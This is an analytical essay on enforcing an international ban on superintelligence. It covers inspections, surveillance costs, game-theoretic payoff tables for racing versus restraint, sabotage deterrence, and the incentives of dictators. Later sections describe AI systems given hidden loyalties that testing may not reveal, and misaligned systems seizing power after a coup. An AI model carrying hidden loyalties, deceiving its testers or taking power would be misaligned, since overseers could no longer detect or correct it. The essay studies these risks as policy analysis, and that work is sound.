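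Foreign intelligence agencies are the main protection against secret AI projects, and the technical body in the MIRI draft would depend mostly on what they found. Nuclear arms control treaties from SALT I to New START set a precedent by allowing each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and forbidding interference with them. But nuclear programs have bigger and more distinctive facilities than a hidden AI project, which needs relatively few chips.

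Members could also ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspicious site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has no right to refuse one, though no member has ever requested one. The MIRI draft would let the United States or China veto an inspection.

A government that cheats cannot be sure its project will stay secret either. It doesn't know which of its officials work for a rival, or what foreign satellites can detect. That uncertainty would probably deter some leaders from starting a large project, but it is much less of a deterrent if a small project is enough to build superintelligence.

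### Ordinary computers and the cost to liberty

MIRI's researchers chose their limits to exclude most household and personal computer use. They estimate that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so sixteen H100s are equivalent to roughly 50 to 160 home computers. If governments had to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved, it would reach home computers within a few years.

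The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for accepting far-reaching surveillance in such a situation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that almost inevitably destroys the civilization that discovers it. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a few common materials, he argues, someone among billions of people would have used one, so governments would have had to stop every attempt in advance.

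Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology would need extremely effective policing, as well as global governance strong enough to restrain states. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software would screen the recordings, and officials would look at anything suspicious. Bostrom does not recommend building this system now and acknowledges that a tyrant could use it, but he argues that it might be better than the destruction of civilization.

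If anyone could train an uncontrollable superintelligence at home, the technology would fit Bostrom's description of a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Even a police force that stopped 99% of attempts would eventually fail, because one success anywhere could be fatal.

A practical objection is that surveillance on this scale would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose governments monitored a billion computers, 1,000 of which were being used for forbidden training. A test that detected 99% of those 1,000 and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would produce 990 correct detections and about a million false alarms. Officials would have to investigate roughly a thousand innocent owners for every guilty one, and people doing legitimate research would probably attract suspicion most often.

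Surveillance of citizens also does not solve the hardest case, in which a government wants to build superintelligence itself. That government would run the monitoring system and could exempt its own project. It would also have a complete record of its opponents' private lives. Bostrom's argument therefore needs strong international control of governments as well as surveillance of individuals, and it is hard to see who could remove a global authority with that much power if it became abusive.

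MIRI mainly argues that governments won't need intrusive controls if they act early. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, its researchers concede that meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years, but only if people keep improving chips and algorithms. They argue that banning those improvements now would affect ordinary people no more than controls on nuclear technology do. They add that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian.

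This is a good argument for starting early, but it assumes the ban on research works. Enforcing that ban would also restrict some people's freedom long before home computers became dangerous. Scher's list includes software that monitors employees' computers, international search warrants, lie detector tests and reviews before publication. Scher warns that bad actors could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

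In the United States, a ban on publishing AI research would also face a constitutional challenge. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists. That is a precedent for restricting ideas, but Scher notes that no court has firmly settled whether this restriction is constitutional.

How much surveillance is acceptable depends partly on how likely disaster is without it. Someone who thinks that home-built superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone may accept cameras in every house, while someone who puts the risk at 1% may fear a permanent police state more. Better detection technology can't settle that disagreement, though tools that reveal only violations would reduce it.

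Astral Codex Ten argues that once a dangerous system needs only the hardware of a university lab, countries that distrust each other can no longer rely on an agreement, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Stopping technology from reaching that point might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. The AI Futures Project wants to avoid both problems by making AI safe while the restrictions last and then ending them. Supporters of a permanent ban would not end the restrictions, so if computing kept getting cheaper, they would eventually have to choose between monitoring ordinary computers and letting the ban fail.

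## When a government would choose not to build

No inspection system would catch every secret project, so a government that obeys a ban has to accept some chance that another government is breaking it. How much risk it can accept depends on what it expects to gain or lose by building superintelligence itself. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how the acceptable risk changes with those gains and losses, but the actual numbers depend on what leaders believe and want.

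### The choice in numbers

Suppose two governments can each build superintelligence or hold back. The values below are assumptions about how much a government would like each outcome.

- **Building first and keeping control (W):** 1
- **A ban that lasts (B):** 0.8
- **A rival building first and keeping control (L):** 0.2
- **Catastrophe, whoever causes it:** 0

Let p be the chance that whoever builds causes a catastrophe. If both governments build, assume each has an even chance of finishing first. A race that avoids catastrophe is then worth 0.6 to each government, the average of 1 for finishing first and 0.2 for finishing second.

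| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.8 | 0.2 × (1 − p) |
| Build | 1 − p | 0.6 × (1 − p) |

If the rival holds back, a government does better by holding back too when B is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means:

p > 1 − B/W = 20%

At p = 10%, building alone is worth 0.9, more than the 0.8 from a ban. If the rival builds, building is still better, at 0.54 compared with 0.18 for not building. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each government does better by building whatever the other does. Both therefore build and end up with 0.54, although both would have preferred the ban.

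At p = 30%, building alone is worth only 0.7, so a government that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. If it expects the rival to build, it does better by racing, which is worth 0.42, than by holding back, which is worth 0.14. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. A treaty between two such governments mainly needs to assure each that the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, the treaty also needs penalties for cheating, because even a government that fully trusts its rival would cheat.

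The 20% threshold doesn't depend on L, so fear of losing the race cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches the same result with a similar model that assigns a value of zero to a world without superintelligence. In that model, the threshold depends on the ratio of the loss from catastrophe to the gain from victory. It is 10% if the ratio is nine, which the essay calls a conservative assumption, and 1% if the ratio is 99. The ratio here is four, because a government that abandons a lasting ban can gain 0.2 or lose 0.8.

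### How cheap computing changes the choice

So far, a government that held back could count on the ban. Now let c be the chance that someone else breaks it and builds. Holding back is then worth:

(1 − c) × B + c × (1 − p) × L

At p = 30%, holding back is worth 0.8 − 0.66c, while building first is still worth 0.7, so holding back is the worse choice once c exceeds about 15%. A leader who thinks superintelligence has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe would rationally break a ban that has a one-in-five chance of failing, even if that leader would be happy with a ban that worked.

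| Chance that someone else breaks the ban | Danger above which holding back is better |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 15% | 30% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 80% | 81% |

As computing costs fall, c rises, and so does the level of danger leaders have to believe in to keep the same ban, even if their views of the technology haven't changed.

If a ban has a constant 1% chance of breaking down each year, its total chance of failure passes the 15% mark after about sixteen years. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and grows by a fifth each year because cheating gets easier, the total passes that mark after eight. How far ahead a leader looks also matters. With the constant 1% risk, a leader who cares only about the next ten years sees a 10% chance of failure and keeps the ban, while one who looks thirty years ahead sees a 26% chance and breaks it.

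The 15% figure is somewhat biased against a ban because it is based on the assumption that a government that defects is certain to finish first. If a hidden rival would have an even chance of beating that government, the limit on c rises to about 26%. Penalties for defecting would raise the limit further.

The case for abstaining is much weaker once a rival is openly building. At p = 30%, abstaining is worth 0.14. Racing with even odds of winning is worth 0.6 × (1 − q), where q is the chance of catastrophe in a race, which may be higher than p because both sides hurry. Abstaining is better only if q is above about 77%. A leader who regards a rival's victory as no better than catastrophe, so that L is 0, would race unless catastrophe were certain. A ban therefore has to stop the first open defection, since few governments would keep abstaining after that.

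### What the published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team chooses how much care to take, and taking more care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the less care it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Teams take less care when they are closely matched, and knowing a rival's progress can lead them to take even less. This is a problem for a ban, because inspectors who show that a rival is close behind may not reassure anyone. But the model assumes that every team is trying to build AI, so it shows how dangerous a race becomes, not whether governments would decline to enter one.

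Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. Let F be the value of finishing first, S the value of finishing second, x the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one, and r the cost of the danger that acceleration creates for both. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when:

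(0.5 − x) × (F − S) > r

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other is careful. Suppose that accelerating raises its chance of finishing first from 50% to 70%, so x is 0.3, and that finishing first is worth 0.8 more than finishing second. The gain is then 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If the loss from the shared danger is greater than that, mutual care becomes stable.

Abraham and colleagues also explain why repeated play, the usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma, may not work. Players who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate, because each can punish the other's cheating later. But the arrival of human-level AI would end the game, so the winner may never face punishment. In their model, cooperation is easier when such AI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Falling computing costs probably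 make cooperation harder, since the nearer superintelligence seems, the less the threat of future punishment deters cheating.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to modeling a ban. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In the model, each state either pauses, which removes all risk, or races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control. Suppose two states are equally matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about who would win. A mutual pause is then stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. For a state to pause while its rival races, losing control has to be about 8.9 times as bad. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these figures to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be as sure that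 racing would bring victory.

A state that is behind is less willing to accept a mutual pause. If the leading state has a 73% chance of winning an equal contest, it will accept a pause when losing control is at least 0.4 times as bad as victory is good. The lagging state needs that ratio to be at least 2.8, because it expects to lose under a pause and can improve its odds by cutting corners. An American president with a secure lead might therefore accept terms that a Chinese leader with the same fears would refuse.

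However, a pause in this model is a successful conditional halt, in which both states take full precautions and one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence. Under a permanent ban, neither state would get one, so these thresholds don't directly apply.

Other work mostly agrees that a high enough shared danger makes restraint possible. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race believe, a race is also likely to provoke a war between great powers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. All these results depend on the assumed size of the danger, so they can't persuade a government that thinks the danger is small.

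Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example. Suppose your country would have a 50% chance of causing extinction if it built superintelligence and your rival a 60% chance, while the eventual risk would be 10% if neither rushed. Hurrying lowers the risk if the rival is hurrying, but adds 40 percentage points if the rival is going slowly. A country that loudly predicts its rival's betrayal may therefore help to cause it. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever others do, and may not want a deal. Building trust between the two sides won't help if one of them is like that.

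### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

A government can sincerely want a lasting ban but be unable to guarantee that its successors will keep it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In the model above, a president who puts the danger at 30% would keep a reliable ban, while a successor who puts it at 10% would break it. The rival knows this when it signs, even if it trusts the current president. If each four-year term brings a 5% chance of a president who would break the ban, the cumulative chance of a breach passes 15% in the fourth term.

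The winner of a race would have the same problem, because nobody could hold it to an earlier promise not to dominate other countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that this gives rivals a reason to attack before the technology arrives. They reject the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes catastrophe more likely and partly because the winner may not be able to dominate everyone else. They also point out that a country can influence whether its opponent races, so it should not treat the opponent's choice as fixed.

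Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that any arms control deal could survive near the point of superintelligence. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument that being a few months behind could mean being behind forever, so each side would be too tempted to rush to build it. The time a government that abandons a ban would need to build the forbidden system is called breakout time. Other governments can respond if breakout time is several years, but promised retaliation may come too late if automated researchers and better algorithms cut it to a few months.

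Hunter Ash, another critic quoted in the essay, makes a related argument by comparing superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons and never use them, which makes mutual deterrence possible. With superintelligence, building and using may be the same act, which would leave the losing side without a second strike. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom well above 50%. That threshold is too high if the ban is reliable. At p = 50%, restraint is the better choice in the model above until the chance of a breach reaches 43%. Ash's argument is much stronger as a warning about undetected cheating than as a claim about the danger itself.

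Inspections could reassure a rival that a government is complying with a ban, but they can also expose that government's secrets. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make this point in a RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. To check compliance, inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. A government that intends to obey the ban might therefore refuse inspections, and its rival could not tell whether it was protecting secrets or hiding violations.

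A permanent ban avoids one part of the commitment problem. Under a conditional halt, somebody has to judge when a project is safe enough to go ahead, and Carlsmith expects governments to worry that the judges would leak a government's best methods to rivals, which could speed up the rivals' secret projects. A permanent ban needs no such review. But it also leaves impatient governments no way to get superintelligence without breaking the ban.

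### Deterring builders by threatening sabotage

If retaliation after the event would come too late, governments could threaten to act earlier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps first by quietly corrupting a training run and, in the extreme case, by bombing the data center. Rivals would have a reason to do so whether they expected the project to succeed or to fail, because a controlled superintelligence would threaten their independence and an uncontrolled one would threaten everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading powers are already in this situation.

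The threat of sabotage is appealing because it could restrain even leaders who don't fear superintelligence. At p = 10%, a government in the model prefers building alone, worth 0.9, to a ban, worth 0.8. Now suppose that rivals might wreck the project, leaving the builder with only 0.6 because it has wasted money and made enemies. Building becomes worse than the ban once the chance of sabotage exceeds one in three.

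*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that deterrence through the threat of sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough ability to sabotage it. Cheaper training makes both conditions harder to meet, because small clusters are much harder to find than large data centers. The threat is therefore much better suited to the next few years than to enforcing a permanent ban.

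Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that the system needs maintenance, so they want states to agree on clear steps of escalation, open their data centers to some scrutiny and build them far from cities. Carlsmith still finds the arrangement dangerously unstable, since it would fail if countries learned to defend their projects. They would have good reason to try. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller lists ways to avert an attack, including hardening and hiding AI facilities, threatening retaliation and offering reassurance. Mueller also notes that a victim may not know who carried out a cyberattack or an act of sabotage, which makes retaliation harder to threaten. China might retaliate against the United States if it mistook an accidental failure in a Chinese data center for an American attack.

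Mistaken beliefs about how powerful AI will be could be just as dangerous. James Fearon, in the same collection, argues that AI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared nuclear rival's arsenal in a first strike or build a perfect defense against it. The target could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks, and the attacker could never test its plan. If leaders accepted this, losing the race would look less terrible, which means a higher L in the model. Raising L from 0.2 to 0.5 lets a ban survive a 22% chance of a breach instead of 15%, and lowers the level of danger at which a government would stay out of a race already under way from 77% to 53%. But as Mueller points out, leaders act on what they expect AI to do. A president who wrongly thinks that a rival is about to neutralize the American deterrent could order an attack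 anyway.

Even stable deterrence would differ from a permanent ban. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep using AI to strengthen their economies and armies, and to deter only destabilizing bids for dominance. Rivals would have to decide which projects count as such bids, and the threshold would change as ordinary AI improved.

### What the world would lose by never building

The value of 0.8 for a lasting ban is probably the most contestable number in the model. This value implies that a world without superintelligence is nearly as good as victory. Some people think such a world would be far worse than victory, because superintelligence might cure diseases and slow aging.

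Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the strongest case for this view. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from aging and disease, and Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and superintelligence could extend that to about 1,400 years by keeping their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

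For a leader who thought this way, B would be worth only 40/1,400 of W, or about 0.03. If a rival would share its cures, L might be close to 1, and the leader would prefer almost anyone's superintelligence to a permanent ban. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) argued that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. An aging leader might find such a gamble especially tempting.

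The 97% figure depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. If people instead value each later year 3% less than the one before, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, the same formulas give a limit of about 44%. Bostrom also accepts that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

The option to delay further weakens the case for rushing, but it also weakens the case for a permanent ban. Suppose the risk starts at 30% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best delay in Bostrom's basic model is then about four and a half years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%. Another year of work would cut the risk by about two percentage points, roughly the share of people who would die during that year and miss out on a long life. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is a little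 over nine years. Never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and safety work hardly reduces it.

Critics object to the premise more than to the arithmetic. The calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers only people alive today, so it gives no weight to everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. Carlsmith calls this a glaring moral omission. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the paper's support for speed "abhorrent" under present conditions. Bostrom replied in an online discussion of the paper that it examines one moral perspective, which is not necessarily the right one overall. The paper doesn't recommend a policy. Still, voters and presidents are people alive today, and many would give more weight to their own families' lives than to the lives of people a thousand years from now.

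Concern for future generations doesn't justify a permanent ban by itself, either. Carlsmith assumes, for illustration, a 0.1% yearly risk that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, destroys civilization. That adds up to about 10% over a century and 30% over roughly 350 years. If superintelligence would end all those other dangers, a permanent ban would eventually expose humanity to more risk than the one-time 30% risk it avoided. A ban of a few decades would add far less risk, and safety researchers could use the time. Carlsmith estimates that delay is worthwhile as long as each year lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which seems easy to achieve for some years but perhaps not for decades.

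Bostrom worries that a permanent ban could also cause a recession and lower people's hopes for the future, leading them to see politics as a fight over a fixed amount of wealth. This is plausible for a ban that stops most AI progress, but much less so for one that leaves current models and specialized tools in use.

Supporters of a ban have several good replies. Narrower AI might produce many of the same cures, as Aguirre hopes, although Carlsmith suspects a ban would sacrifice more than Aguirre expects. Ordinary medicine might also extend life. Bostrom agrees that a foreseeable breakthrough against aging would make a much longer delay reasonable, because most people alive today could then expect to survive the wait. The best reply is that a ban is reversible, unlike extinction, so a leader who is unsure about the benefits and the dangers has a reason to keep the option of building superintelligence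 later.

That reply supports a ban that people call permanent but would lift if the evidence changed. Bostrom doubts they would lift it. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so each new group of leaders may find its own reasons to wait a little longer. A tightly enforced worldwide ban would make this more likely, because no country could build superintelligence and show the others what they were missing. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence "would be a serious mistake", and also that imperfect enforcement means humanity won't really have that option.

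This disagreement affects whether the ban would survive, regardless of who is right about the ethics. If B were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the danger would have to exceed 50% before a government preferred even a perfectly reliable ban to building alone.

### Would every government that understood the danger sign?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think these calculations use the wrong odds. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online material for their book, they argue that building a superintelligence would be suicide because nobody knows how to control one, so any country that understood the threat would want to sign and help enforce a treaty. They concede that a reckless state might try if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they think the evidence is far from supporting those odds.

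The model's results match their view when the danger is very low or very high. With a 5% danger, building alone is worth 0.95 and a ban is worth 0.8, so a government would build. With a 95% danger, building is worth 0.05, and a government would hold back unless it thought the ban was about 95% likely to fail. If every leader were nearly certain of catastrophe and knew that the others were too, a treaty would mainly serve to catch the few people who disagreed.

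But "understanding" then means accepting Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate, which many experts on the danger don't share. Hinton's and Bengio's estimates go no higher than 20%. Those estimates also cover cases in which no government builds superintelligence, so p could be higher. But a leader who used them for p would be at or below the threshold for a prisoner's dilemma, even with a perfectly reliable ban. Such a leader might still build, despite understanding the danger about as well as two of the field's founders do.

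Leaders may also think the danger applies mainly to other people's projects. A government that puts the risk at 50% for its rival but 10% for its own scientists would see building alone as worth 0.9. It could agree with every general warning about superintelligence and still trust its own safety team. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that such a government doesn't understand how far everyone is from a solution. They may be right, but a proud government could easily make that mistake.

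Their example of North Korea is weaker than they suggest. They note that the country has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders don't want to die. But it did build them, and a ban on superintelligence has to prevent building. The example supports the claim that rulers avoid obvious suicide, but not that they obey treaties against dangerous technology.

If a government remains unconvinced, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the threat of force, as the MIRI draft does. That threat might well stop a small country, but nobody could safely coerce the US or Chinese government, so the argument again depends on changing that government's mind.

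They would also accept a temporary ban. They think delaying superintelligence for about eighty years, as long as nuclear controls have lasted, "might well be enough". Even a constant 1% yearly chance of failure would give the ban about a 55% chance of failing within eighty years. On the values used here, a government would have to put the danger at around 60% to keep such a ban out of self-interest.

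## What authoritarian rulers stand to gain and lose

The payoff model treats a government as a single actor that weighs outcomes for its country. Rulers also want to stay in office, and some dictators have to do so to survive. Political scientists have studied how such motives affect policy, but never for a technology that might kill whoever builds it. Nuclear weapons are the closest case with enough data, but a ruler who builds them can stay fairly safe by not using them.

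### Whom a ruler has to please

Selectorate theory is an influential account of leaders' motives. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) presents it as a mathematical model. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group of them whose support the leader needs to keep power. In a democracy this coalition is a large part of the electorate, while in a dictatorship it may be a few generals, relatives or party officials.

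Leaders can reward their coalition with public goods, which benefit everyone, or with private goods such as bribes and monopolies. Suppose a leader has $1,000, enough to provide a public good worth $20 to each citizen. If the leader needs only ten supporters, they will prefer to split the money and get $100 each. But a hundred supporters would get only $10 each, so they would prefer the public good.

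A catastrophic superintelligence would kill a dictator and the whole coalition too, so dictators have reason to want protection from it, even though such protection is a public good and they generally have less reason than elected leaders to provide public goods. The theory is more useful when superintelligence works as intended. A dictator with a small coalition could keep most of the resulting wealth, whereas an elected leader would have to share it widely and would probably leave office within a few years.

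Dictators also have more to fear from losing office. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) sorted national leaders into five groups by coalition size. In the group with the smallest coalitions, 46% lost power irregularly, mostly through coups and revolts, and 15% died by assassination, execution or other political violence. In the group with the largest coalitions, the figures were under 1% and about 2%. The gap in violent deaths is partly because democracies are more common today and many of their former leaders are still alive.

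Selectorate theory has serious critics. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the theory's main statistical tests leave out important variables, which biases their results. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the idea of a winning coalition is much use in autocracies, where formal rules for replacing a leader may not exist or may not matter. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have since developed another measure of coalition size, which they compare with eight common indicators of regime type in *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022). The difference in how dictators and elected leaders lose power is less vulnerable to this criticism, because it needs only a rough division between the two groups.

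### Regimes that depend on one person

Some autocrats answer to a party leadership or a group of officers who can remove them. In a personalist regime, one ruler controls appointments, the security forces and most policy. This difference may matter more for a ban than whether a country is a democracy or a dictatorship. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) presents evidence that civilian autocracies with powerful elites are no more likely to start military conflicts than democracies. Personalist rulers face no such elite, and the people who become personalist rulers tend to be more willing to use force.

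Personalist regimes have also been more likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012) used two sets of dates for nuclear weapons programs between 1946 and 2009. Under the first set, personalist regimes were pursuing the bomb in 5.4% of their years, compared with 2.7% for other regimes. Under the second, the figures were 7% and 2.1%. After adjusting for military resources, wealth and the number of neighboring countries, and leaving out very small economies, Way and Weeks estimated that personalist regimes had five to six times the odds of pursuing the bomb that other regimes had.

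These figures count every year of a program, so slow programs weigh more than fast ones. Libya, for example, spent 33 years seeking a bomb and never got one. When Way and Weeks looked only at the start of programs, the yearly chance of starting one was about 2.5 times as high in a personalist regime in their simplest model. But the two datasets contain only 17 and 15 starts, and some versions of this result are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

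Even if the 2.5-fold difference is real, it doesn't mean that every personalist ruler would break a ban. If other regimes each had a 1% chance of starting a covert AI project in a given year, a personalist regime would have a 2.5% chance. Over ten years, the chance would be about 22% for a personalist regime and 10% for any other. A ban would be much more likely to last if only one government had those odds than if twenty did.

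A personalist ruler may also be poorly informed about the danger. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a model of how this happens to a rational dictator. Repression reduces the immediate threat to the regime but makes losing power worse for the dictator, who then starts to value loyalty over competence in subordinates. This makes a serious mistake more likely. Mao's Great Leap Forward is an example of a disastrous policy that better-informed subordinates could not stop.

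Suppose a ruler starts out thinking that a planned AI system has a 50% chance of being uncontrollable. The ruler's scientists will always call a safe system safe, but out of fear they will also call an uncontrollable one safe 90% of the time. Their reassurance should lower the ruler's estimate of the danger only to 47%. A ruler who wrongly believes they would call an uncontrollable system safe just 10% of the time would lower the estimate to 9%, which is low enough that the ruler would build the system even if the ban were reliable. Flattery therefore does the most damage to rulers who don't allow for it. Some dictators learn to encourage franker debate in their inner circle.

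Elected leaders also hear from AI companies, which have a reason to be reassuring because they profit from building AI. But employees in a democracy can contradict their company in public, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, with much less fear of prison than they would have under an authoritarian ruler.

Evidence on whether personalist rulers keep their promises is mostly indirect. *The Personalist Penalty* finds that economic growth in autocracies with strong institutions is statistically indistinguishable from growth in democracies, and that the poor results are concentrated in personalist regimes. Gehlbach, one of the researchers, attributes this to whether a government can make credible commitments, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Personalist Penalty*. That is plausible, but a country can scare off investors and still comply with an arms treaty. Autocracies as a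 whole have also signed investment treaties more often than democracies and seem to have complied with them better.

CNAS (2021) reports that personalist regimes rose from 23% of autocracies in 1988 to 40% in 2010, when the data end. China, the most important case for a ban, is hard to classify. Way and Weeks count Mao as a personalist ruler but not Jiang Zemin, who governed with a stronger party leadership. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay on, so the country has probably moved some way back toward rule by one person.

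### Why a dictator might build

A dictator needs an army to deter foreign enemies, but a capable army can also carry out a coup. Saddam Hussein feared a coup so much that he limited communication even between senior officers, which left Iraqi commanders almost unable to plan or train together. Way and Weeks think nuclear weapons appeal to dictators partly because scientists, rather than soldiers, hold the new military power.

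Superintelligence could let a ruler do without soldiers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a head of state could replace troops and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Today even dictators depend on people who can refuse an order, go on strike or change sides. In the $1,000 example, a ruler who no longer needed ten supporters could stop paying them and keep all the money.

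Autocrats could also use AI to monitor and censor citizens and to identify political opponents. This is a weaker reason to build superintelligence, because more limited AI can already do much of this. Autocrats would therefore lose less than it might seem under a ban that left existing systems in use. That makes them more likely to sign, though it is an uncomfortable argument for the ban.

An aging ruler has a further reason to want the treatments superintelligence might provide. In selectorate theory, supporters stay loyal because they expect future rewards, and a dying leader cannot deliver them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that leaders in the year of their death from a chronic illness faced almost four times a healthy leader's risk of domestic removal. Being ten years older raised the risk of irregular removal by about 60%. A treatment that kept an old dictator healthy would also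 protect the dictator's power. A thirty-year ban may also be effectively permanent for a ruler in their seventies.

On September 3, 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up part of a conversation between Xi and Vladimir Putin, both 72, about living longer. Xi said that people could soon live to 150, and Putin suggested that continual organ transplants could bring "immortality", according to Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025). Al Jazeera's *Putin and Xi caught on hot mic talking about living to 150* (2025) reported that Putin later confirmed the conversation. Pattillo (2025) notes that scientists doubt the transplant idea, partly because surgeons cannot transplant a brain.

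The exchange proves very little. The recording lasted less than a minute and caught only fragments, according to The Insider's *Xi, Putin, and Kim caught on hot mic in Beijing*. Many people in their seventies talk about medicine, and the reported remarks were about transplants rather than AI. A strong wish to live longer could also make a ruler more afraid of a technology that might kill everyone. The broader evidence doesn't show that illness makes leaders reckless either. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, economic growth was about two percentage points higher in the year a leader died of a chronic illness, which they interpret as the result of an effort to keep supporters loyal.

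### Why a dictator might hold back

A secure dictator already has most of what superintelligence could offer. An AI system that nobody controls would take away the dictator's power even if it left people alive. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* points out that rulers may also fear for their own children. Both motives are more dependable than an appeal to conscience because neither requires a ruler to care about humanity in general.

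A system that works could be just as dangerous to the ruler, because someone else has to build and run it. Forethought warns that the head of an AI project could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which they could pass on to each new generation until the army was using AI secretly loyal to the project's head. Testing might not reveal this if nobody outside the project had equally capable AI. The plotters would not have to control the whole army, since past coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions.

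The ruler could try to run the project personally, but would still have to trust the AI. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter points out that people who seize power with AI have to rely on it and can't easily use other people to control it. That would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take over. Forethought also accepts that a coup using a misaligned system might succeed only until the system itself seized power.

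The members of a winning coalition have their own reason to object, since a ruler with loyal machines no longer needs them. A party leadership that saw this coming could try to stop the project or replace the ruler. This would be much harder in a personalist regime, where the ruler keeps subordinates divided and closely watched.

The payoff model counts victory as 1 and catastrophe as 0. A secure ruler might value a lasting ban at 0.8, in which case holding back is better if building superintelligence has more than a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. A dictator who sees a 60% chance of being overthrown might value the ban at 0.8 while in power but at 0 after an overthrow. The ban is then worth 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.3, to this dictator, so the chance of catastrophe has to exceed about 70% before holding back is better.

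The risk of an AI-enabled coup works in the opposite direction. Let s be the chance that the system works but someone inside the regime uses it to depose the ruler, an outcome the ruler also values at 0. Building alone is then worth (1 − p) × (1 − s), where p is still the chance of catastrophe. If the ban is reliable, holding back is better when:

p > 1 − B/(1 − s)

The table shows the danger above which a ruler would hold back.

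| Value of a lasting ban (B) | No coup risk | 20% coup risk | 40% coup risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 63% | 50% |

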